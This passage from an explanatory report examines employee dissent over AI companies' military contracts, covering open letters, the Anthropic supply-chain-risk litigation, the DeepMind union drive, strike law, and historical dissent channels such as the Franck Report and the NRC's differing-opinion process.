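Nolan writes that OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman in turn suggested that companies should not abandon democratic norms because they dislike the people in power. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

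The letter's signatories had asked OpenAI and Google to refuse together, because a company that refuses alone can lose the work to a rival. Once OpenAI had signed a contract, Google's staff could no longer offer their leaders the protection of a joint refusal. OpenAI could also say it had respected the two limits, so its employees now had to argue about the contract's wording instead of whether to sign one.

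On 4 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, had filed a brief supporting the company, which they signed in a personal capacity.

A brief like this, called an amicus brief, gives a court information or arguments from people who are not parties to the case. The employees warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Because they were helping a rival of their employers, a judge could not easily dismiss the brief as an attempt to protect their own company's interests.

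### The April letter and "any lawful use"

While Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon in April, hundreds of its AI researchers wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports more than 560 signatories, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers.

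This demand went much further than the two limits in the February letter. The signatories reasoned that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google's staff could not see how the military was using their models there. A promise not to build autonomous weapons would be worth little if nobody at the company could tell when the military had broken it. This argument would apply even if the Pentagon fully intended to keep its promises.

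Google announced its classified agreement within days of the letter. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the Pentagon's agreements with Google and several other AI companies allowed "any lawful use" of their technology. The agreements reportedly ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gave the companies no right to control or veto the government's use of their systems.

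These terms mention both uses that the February letter opposed, so a company can tell its staff that it listened. But much depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. If an officer approves 50 targets in a minute after a model has selected them, the Pentagon might call that appropriate control while an engineer at Google might disagree. Without a veto, Google could do little more than complain.

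### The court rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic has won one of its two cases and lost the other. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

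On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk of someone sabotaging or "otherwise" manipulating a product the government buys. The majority interpreted "manipulate" broadly enough to include controlling how a product operates. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop Claude from doing military work the contract allowed. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law applied to the company's actions regardless of its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

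The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivering it. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it on defence work, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

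Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. It argued that the majority had taken a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" and extended it to practically every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

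If the September ruling stands, doing what the February letter asked will be riskier for other companies. A company that trained its model to refuse surveillance or autonomous killing could be designated on the same reasoning, even if its motives were sincere. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has already cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Former OpenAI staff and the 2025 restructuring

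Former employees can also write letters, and they have less to fear because the company can no longer fire them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure so that its governing nonprofit would no longer control the business. In April, Todor Markov and 11 other former employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept their brief, which accused the company of abandoning the mission that had attracted them.

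Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined more than 20 other experts in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Five of the nine had also signed the brief. Goldman (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the signatories asked the officials to stop the restructuring, demand more information and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to the public, and that its leaders had defended nonprofit control in 2023 as a way to keep the company focused on its mission.

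OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would become stronger and that the business would take a legal form similar to Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

These signatories wrote to two attorneys general who could block the plan, since OpenAI needed approval from both. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The letter probably contributed, but a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also appealed to the state's attorney general in early April, mainly to ensure the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. The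 attorneys general may also have had the same doubts before anyone wrote to them.

### Whether the letters changed anything

| Appeal | Demand | Signatories | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and brief on OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | 12 former employees on the brief; more than 30 experts on the letter, nine of them former employees | OpenAI said the nonprofit would become stronger | In May OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control |
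| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI staff by 10 March | Altman promised the same limits as Anthropic | Both companies signed deals that mention the limits but reportedly give them no veto |
| Letter to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | Adopt the same limits for Gemini | More than 100 Google AI staff | Dean had already backed Anthropic's position | Dean signed the March brief; Google made its deal anyway |
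| Brief for Anthropic, March 2026 | Overturn the Pentagon's designation | More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff | The government defended the designation | One designation struck down, the other upheld |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | More than 560 Google staff | No public reply appears to exist | Google announced its agreement within days |

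The February letter achieved part of its stated aim by showing staff at two rival companies that hundreds of others objected. Within two weeks, more than 30 employees of those companies had signed a court brief, and by April more than 20 senior people at Google had backed a broader demand. This is what we would expect if the first letter had made people more willing to act. However, the dispute also became more serious during those weeks, which could have persuaded the same people to act without any letter.

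It is harder to show that the letter changed company policy. The day after it appeared, Altman promised to keep the same limits, but OpenAI was already negotiating with the Pentagon and may have planned to make that promise anyway. Google had dropped its pledge against building AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so its April agreement followed a direction it had already chosen. It is also hard to credit the brief for Anthropic with the August victory. Judge Lin ruled mainly on retaliation and the limits of the law, while the employees had emphasised competitiveness. Outsiders filed 15 briefs in the Washington case alone.

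Employee protest has sometimes been followed by a clearer change. In 2018, staff objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

Critics of open letters object that signing takes a minute and an anonymous signatory risks almost nothing, so an executive can reasonably doubt that the signatory would do anything more. The February letter contained no threat to resign, unlike the one that most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023. Executives at Google and OpenAI could weigh the February letter against the billions of dollars that Anthropic said it had lost by refusing the Pentagon.

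About half the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that they saw a risk in signing publicly. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 had also done so anonymously. But this answers the objection that signing carries little risk only for the named signatures. It strengthens the objection to the anonymous ones, because those signatories avoided the risk.

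An open letter that requires names may get fewer signatures than an anonymous one, but each signature is stronger evidence that someone might quit. Suppose that at a company with 1,000 employees, 100 would resign over a policy and another 500 dislike it but would stay. If all 600 sign an anonymous letter, management learns how unpopular the policy is, but only one signatory in six would leave. Now suppose the letter requires names, and only 80 of the first group and 120 of the second sign. The total falls to 200, but two in five would leave. An executive who looked only at the totals would take the second letter less seriously, even though its signatories are more than twice as likely to leave.

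Organisers could give management both kinds of information by publishing a verified anonymous count alongside the names of people willing to sign openly, as the February letter did. They could also ask signatories privately what they would do if the company refused, and publish only the totals. The risk is that if 600 people objected to a policy but only ten said they would leave, management would know it could safely ignore them.

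## Threats to leave, strikes and unions

Staff can threaten to leave together or stop work, which can put more pressure on management than an open letter. Whether management believes the threat depends mainly on how many essential staff take part, whether they have another source of income, and how long the organisation can run without them.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and 50 of them know how to train its next model. If ten of those 50 stop work, the other 40 can probably reorganise and continue. If 40 stop, the training stops too, even though they are less than 1% of the staff. A walkout by 1,000 people in sales and recruitment would be much larger but would delay the model less.

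Suppose those 40 could live on their savings for six months, while the company could sell its current model for a year before customers began to leave. The company could outlast a strike, and because the 40 know this, they may never begin one. But if a rival offers all of them jobs, they no longer need to come back, and waiting only weakens the company's position.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

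On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. By Monday hundreds of employees had signed a letter warning that they might resign and join a new Microsoft unit under Altman and Brockman. They said they would do so imminently unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to remove Altman.

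This threat was highly credible. Over 90% of staff had signed, and if they had left, the board could hardly have kept a team able to build new models. Microsoft had assured the signatories of jobs. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have resumed a lot of their work there. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

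The signatories also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some employees later told a reporter that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft. If so, the letter overstated support for Altman. But the directors could not tell which signatures were sincere, and they risked losing the company if they guessed wrong.

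Staff who act together do not necessarily make a company more cautious. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the company's mission ahead of its investors, and the staff forced it to take back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI had a law firm review the episode, and according to the company's summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The staff therefore did not clearly reject a safety policy, but they weakened the board that could have dismissed a chief executive over one, because later directors know what happened to those who dismissed Altman.

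### The pledge against missile-defence research

In 1985, the year David Parnas resigned from his advisory panel, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986 about 6,500 people at American universities had signed. About 3,700 were professors or senior researchers, and most of the others were graduate students. The signatories included 57% of the faculty at the country's 20 leading physics departments.

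The programme could manage without the signatories, because most of its money went to defence companies and government laboratories, and other academics still sent it thousands of proposals. Most signatories also found the pledge easy to keep, since they had never taken this money and could apply for grants elsewhere. This helped the organisers recruit people, but it meant that the government lost little labour it had been counting on.

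The research went ahead, but the pledge made it harder for the administration to claim that leading physicists supported the project. Congress gave the programme about a third less than Reagan requested for 1987. Nobody can say how much of the cut was due to the pledge, because Congress was also trying to reduce the budget deficit and many members thought a missile shield would undermine arms control.

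### The Project Nimbus sit-ins

On 16 April 2024 Google employees occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, the contract with Israel that Google and Amazon had won in 2021. Google fired 28 people that week and more over the following days. HR NEWS reports that the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50, and that Google confirmed further dismissals but not that number.

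Google said the protesters had occupied workspaces and made colleagues feel unsafe, and that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in the disruption. Some of the fired workers replied that many of those dismissed had never entered the occupied offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, that Google had punished them for protected activity. No outcome appears to be public.

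The outcome of the complaint could depend on who went inside. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* that a company could dismiss workers who had seized its buildings, even though the company had itself broken labour law. An employee who joined the occupation would therefore have a weak case, while one who only stood outside with a banner would have a stronger one.

The 28 dismissed employees were less than 0.02% of Google's workforce, and nothing suggests that the company needed them to carry out the Nimbus contract. They could interrupt work for a day, but Google could easily replace them, and it kept the contract. The dismissals did make other staff aware of it. Sofia Liguori, who later resigned from DeepMind, first learned about the contract from news of the firings. The London office had no movement against it at the time, but she later joined the union drive there.

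### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign at DeepMind began in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. Two trade unions were already organising at Google's British business over more conventional concerns. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* mentions the mass layoffs of 2023, pay and grievance procedures.

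In spring 2026, DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favour of asking Google to recognise the union. Engadget dates the vote to April, when staff had heard that Google was close to its deal with the Pentagon, but the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates it to May.

The 98% was a share of CWU members at DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that staff outside the union had no vote. The union has not published its membership there, so the result shows how united the members were but provides almost no evidence of support across the office. If 100 members voted, it shows that about a tenth of the roughly 1,000 staff in the London office wanted a union, whereas if 600 voted, it shows a clear majority.

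In early May the unions wrote to Google asking it to recognise them. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the staff had four demands:

- Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
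- Each employee should have a right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

Restoring the old promise might achieve less than its supporters hope. Engadget reports that staff wanted Google to rule out technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people". Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could say that injury is not its primary purpose, even if an army uses it to injure people. Google also won the Nimbus contract while the old promise was in force.

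DeepMind staff also considered a "research strike", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini but continue other tasks. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one software developer said that leaders had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and had answered questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team. The developer said staff would discuss a research strike if negotiations through the union failed too. No research strike appears to have taken place.

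On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The meetings produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the start. Bot Mutiny reports that on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

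### How a British union wins recognition

Recognition means the employer accepts a union as the negotiator for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. An employer can do this voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can use a statutory procedure, which Parliament made easier in April 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Threshold or time limit | Position at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
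| Request | The union asks in writing for recognition and names the bargaining unit | The employer must have at least 21 workers; it has 10 working days to answer | Google declined on 19 May |
| Talks | The two sides negotiate, often with help from Acas | 20 working days, or longer if both agree | Talks failed |
| Application | The Central Arbitration Committee checks whether it can accept the case | At least 10% of the unit must be union members; ministers may lower this to as little as 2% | Filed on 12 November |
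| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree which staff to include, or the committee decides | Normally 20 working days to agree | The unions propose a unit of roughly 1,000 staff |
| Ballot | An independent person runs a secret vote; the committee can skip it if most of the unit already belong to the union | More votes for than against | Not yet held |
| Result | If the union wins, the two sides agree how to bargain, or the committee imposes a method | 30 working days to agree; a union that loses must usually wait three years to try again | Not yet reached |

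The April changes removed two requirements for union recognition. A union used to have to show when it applied that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. It also needed votes from at least 40% of the whole unit, as well as a majority of those voting. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the London unit at 1,200 people, so the old rule would have required 480 votes in favour. Under the new rule, if 500 people vote and 300 support the union, it wins with the votes of a quarter of the unit. Employees who opposed the union could previously help defeat it by not voting, but now they have to vote against it.

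By 1 December the ballot had not taken place. The organisers expected it within months and hoped that more than half the office would vote. The committee had not said publicly when it would decide on the application.

The recognition procedure can be slow, and unions sometimes lose. The CWU applied under the old rules on 15 May 2025 for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

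Since 30 October 2026, British law has also given unions a way to seek access to workplaces. Another union, Prospect, soon reached an agreement with Google that lets it speak to the company's British employees in person and online but does not require Google to bargain with it. Google said it had made the agreement to comply with the law and wanted to preserve "direct dialogue" with staff, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

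### What Google would have to negotiate

If the unions win recognition, the law will require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over the four demands about military work. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management makes this argument, and management is right about the legal duty. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on only the same three subjects.

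Google may still choose to discuss other subjects, and recognition would give the unions more ways to persuade it. For example, they could offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics body. They would also meet management regularly and could ask about military work, although Google could decline to answer. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the aim was to get "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in decisions about releasing models, or even on Alphabet's board, none of which British recognition law guarantees.

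American law covers more, since a recognised union can bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". A right to refuse certain assignments could well count as one of these conditions, but the choice of customers probably would not. The Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance* (1981) that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons. Ending Google's military contracts, as the unions demand, would be a similar decision about what business the company does.

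### A contractual right to refuse

A British employer can normally discipline an employee who refuses a lawful and reasonable instruction. If the employment contract included a right to refuse, a manager could reassign the employee but not punish them for refusing. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's organisers want the right to refuse work on technology that could let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

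It is hard to decide how closely an employee's work must be connected with the use she objects to before she can refuse to do it. British law has faced this problem in medicine. The Abortion Act 1967 lets staff with a conscientious objection refuse to "participate" in an abortion, except where it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two senior midwives in Glasgow argued that this also let them refuse to supervise colleagues caring for the patients. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right covered only hands-on involvement.

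A similarly narrow clause at DeepMind would protect an engineer whom Google asked to adapt Gemini for choosing targets, but not most of the people who build Gemini, since they improve one general model and the military is only one of its users. A clause broad enough to include them would let them refuse most of their ordinary work. A workable compromise might cover any task done for a military customer, plus any change to a model made mainly at that customer's request. Staff would need to know who had asked for each change, which Google might be unable to tell them if the work was classified.

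Google has another reason to resist a broad clause. If 40 of the 50 people who can do a task use the right to refuse in the same week, the task stops, as in a strike, but they keep their pay and don't need to hold a ballot. The company might therefore ask for a limit on how many people can refuse at once, or for enough notice to train replacements. With such a limit, staff could still refuse work on grounds of conscience but would find it harder to stop a project.

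### Whether the law protects an ethical strike

A British union does not need recognition to call a strike, but it must win a lawful ballot of the members it wants to call out and give the employer ten days' notice. The strike must also concern a "trade dispute", meaning one wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or how work is allocated among staff. If the strike meets these conditions, the employer cannot sue the union for organising it or fairly dismiss employees for taking part. Otherwise, Google could ask a court to stop the strike, and strikers would lose most of their protection against dismissal.

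A strike only to make Google end a military contract would probably fail this test. In *BBC v. Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff who opposed apartheid threatened to stop the broadcast of a football cup final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse work on such broadcasts.

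The DeepMind staff's demand for an individual right to refuse resembles the term Denning described, so it is a better legal basis for a strike than the demand to end the contracts, though not a safe one. Lord Cross said in a 1982 House of Lords case that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to write its demand into employment contracts. Parliament also tightened the definition of a trade dispute that year by adding the words "wholly or mainly". A court would have to decide whether staff really wanted to change their own duties or were using the clause to change which customers Google serves. Statements that the union's purpose is to end the contracts would help Google's lawyers.

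A research strike would need a ballot too, because staff would be refusing part of the work they had agreed to do. Google could tell them it would not accept partial work, and could then stop paying them altogether. A British union also could not lawfully call a strike at OpenAI or Anthropic simply to support staff at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny reports that the organisers hope those companies' employees in Britain will copy their campaign, but each group would need a dispute with its own employer.

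In the United States, section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. HR NEWS explains that under *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), this protection can cover political advocacy related to their interests as employees. A researcher protesting about what she has to build would fit that description better than one protesting about another department's contract.

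American law does not protect every form of protest, even over a protected cause. Employers can generally dismiss people who refuse some of their tasks while continuing to do the rest, so a research strike would be riskier than a full strike. Employees cannot be fired for joining a lawful full strike over their working conditions, but the company can hire permanent replacements. Staff who count as supervisors, who may include some senior researchers, have no section 7 protection.

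A moral purpose does not make an otherwise illegal strike or boycott legal. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal boycott of companies that were not party to the dispute. Google staff would have a stronger legal position than the dockworkers because they would be striking against their own employer, but they could not rely on good motives alone.

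### How much pressure DeepMind staff could apply

DeepMind would struggle to replace many of its researchers. Steinhorn, whose article favours the union, reports that the company's human resources team worries about losing people and that there have been no layoffs in years. The technology changes so fast that a recruit may finish learning about one model just as the next one replaces it. Liguori told her that systems such as Gemini need continual maintenance, so their makers could not withstand a strike.

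A research strike would put much less immediate pressure on Google than a halt in maintenance. Gemini would keep running while staff stopped improving it, and Google has researchers elsewhere who could take over some of the work. The damage would grow as rivals released better models. Striking staff would lose pay in the meantime and would have no collective job offer like the one Microsoft made in 2023, although many could find work individually at other AI companies.

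Most of this depends on how many critical staff would join. A vote for union recognition does not show that, because an employee can support the union for better pay and still refuse to strike over Gaza. A separate strike ballot would be a better indication. Some organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable.

### What management and sceptical staff think

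Google says it prefers to talk to employees directly. In *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026), a spokesperson calls going to Acas "a standard next step" and says the company values constructive dialogue with its staff. In November Google said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. Steinhorn's sources say management initially told staff unions were undemocratic, but became more cautious after Liguori's resignation. They also say the company is considering changes to the lifetime ban on criticism in existing contracts.

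Google also defends the military work itself. In April a spokeswoman said Google was proud to belong to a group of companies supporting national security, and repeated its stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An executive who thinks the military contracts are right has reason to oppose the union even if its members behave reasonably, because they want to end those contracts.

Staff who oppose the union have said little in public, so their reasons and numbers are unclear. Some probably object to its aims. According to HR NEWS, Liguori told The Intercept that most colleagues seemed to support limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed much more about military work in general. Many accepted the argument that Western countries must defend themselves against Russia and China.

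A recognised union would bargain for these colleagues too, whether or not they joined it. Someone who wants Google to keep its defence contracts but insist on human control of weapons might reasonably hesitate to support organisers who want those contracts to end. She will be able to vote only on whether the unions should negotiate on her behalf, not on the two issues separately.

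## Dissent by researchers who work for the state

Google's British staff can strike if they have a lawful trade dispute, but US federal employees may not strike at all. In 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking.

Disclosure can also carry heavier penalties for a government researcher, because a state can imprison a leaker, while a company can dismiss and sue her. Under the US Espionage Act of 1917, giving national defence information to a person not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison for each offence, and courts do not let the accused argue that the public needed to know. A researcher whose agency withdraws her security clearance will usually lose her job. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, cannot examine whether the agency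 had good reason to withdraw the clearance.

A researcher who works for the state is usually safer from ordinary dismissal than one at a company. Before an agency dismisses a permanent employee, it must give her notice, written reasons and a chance to reply. If it still dismisses her, she can appeal to an appeals board.

Her managers may also say that she is defying the voters. That claim is weaker when the policy is secret, as it was in 1945, or when staff believe their agency is breaking a law, because elected legislators passed that law too.

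### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic policy, concluded that the country should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton told staff at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory about this conclusion the next day. A committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, had finished its response by 11 June.

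*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, since other countries might have bombs within ten years. Only international control could then prevent an arms race, and control would depend on trust. A country that had built such a weapon secretly and dropped it without warning would struggle to win that trust. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. This was mainly an argument about American security, so an official could accept it without sharing the scientists' moral doubts.

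Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Compton attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb might save by ending the war. The question then went to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, whose members were Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, describes the panel as the link between scientists and policymakers. On 16 June the panel reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee kept to its decision.

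Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then appealed to President Truman on moral grounds. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), he reminded colleagues at other sites that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest had been far more dangerous for them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then.

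Other scientists disagreed. Five days earlier the Chicago laboratory had polled 150 of its staff:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present | 39 | 26% |
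| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular answer was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration" could mean bombing a city or a nearly empty area. An official could add the first two rows and say that 61% supported an attack on Japan, while Szilard could add the middle three and say that 83% wanted some kind of demonstration first.

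Szilard sent the petition through official channels. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Groves, the head of the project. The Nuclear Museum recounts that Groves, who disliked Szilard and wanted to keep the petition from Truman, did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. The order to drop the bomb had already gone out on 25 July. An assistant in Stimson's office filed the petition as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

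A faster route to officials might not have changed anything. The Interim Committee had decided before Franck's group met, the government's most senior scientific advisers disagreed with the dissenters, and officials badly wanted to end the war. But officials never considered the petition, because its signatories had to send it through the people whose decision they wanted overturned. The signatories could not appeal to the public while the bomb was secret, and they had more influence once they could.

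### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Some agencies now have procedures that stop a superior from holding back a dissenting message as Groves did. The US State Department's procedure dates from the Vietnam War. In 1970 a group of its staff signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire them. The official did not fire them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). In February 1971 the department gave officers a right to submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty". It formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association.

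An employee can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to send a message about a foreign policy issue to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers. Supervisors, including ambassadors, cannot stop or alter it (The Foreign Service Journal (2011)). The planning staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and reply substantively within 30 to 60 (Congressional Research Service (2017)). The employee can ask for wider or narrower circulation, and the department's inspector general can investigate misuse of the channel (Congressional Research Service (2017)). Under the rules of the State Department (1998), contractors, retired staff and foreign citizens could not use the channel.

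Nobody can calculate how often these messages work, because the department keeps them secret. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public examples that the messages "may rarely impact foreign policy". In 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and 20 of his staff protested against American silence over the Pakistani army's killings there. The policy continued and Washington recalled Blood. In 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his spokesman replied that they could accept the policy or leave.

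The Foreign Service Journal (2011) is more positive and claims that some of the hundreds of messages sent over the decades led to changes. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told senators in 2021 that dissent messages had affected his thinking and actions (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). Both claims are hard to check, and Blinken had an obvious reason to say that he listened to dissent.

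An older account, the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, suggests why the Dissent Channel might fail. A veteran official in Washington admitted that he did not read cables from embassies when he was busy. He thought a memo made a difference when a policymaker had to tick yes or no on it. The channel guarantees its users a reply but does not require anyone to reconsider the policy.

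### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, comes closer to giving dissenting staff a decision. Its disputes resemble those at AI companies because they often concern how likely an accident is. Staff who disagree with a draft can file a "non-concurrence" before the agency settles its position. Afterwards, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, which the NRC (2015) defines as a "conscientious expression of a judgment" that differs from an established view, decision or policy. The opinion need not allege that anyone broke a rule.

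One case shows how the procedure works. It was about whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling water after an accident. The dates come from NRC records.

1. The employee submitted a written opinion on 6 October 2008, and the programme's manager accepted it that day.
2. On 4 November a senior manager appointed a panel to review it. Filers can suggest names for one of the panel's members.
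3. The panel studied the evidence and reported on 19 March 2009.
4. The senior manager sent the employee a written decision on 27 May.
5. The case went to appeal in July.

The first decision took almost eight months. A decision that slow would come too late to help Joan, whose company will release its model in three weeks. When the NRC (2023) revised the rules, it added a rapid resolution process.

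The NRC does not appear to publish how often an employee's objection changes the outcome, but panels have upheld some objections at least in part. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerned radioactive waste shipments from a plant in Washington state. The panel could not understand why the agency had accepted part of the plant operator's review, and it upheld the employee's objection on that point. In another case, a panel recommended clearer guidance and better communication with the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, summed up that result in the title of a critical article, *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong*.

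Still, the procedure would give Joan three things that OpenAI's policy does not: a review of whether her managers' decision was right, a written answer from someone senior, and an appeal. An AI company could adopt all three without giving up its power to decide.

### The declarations of 2025

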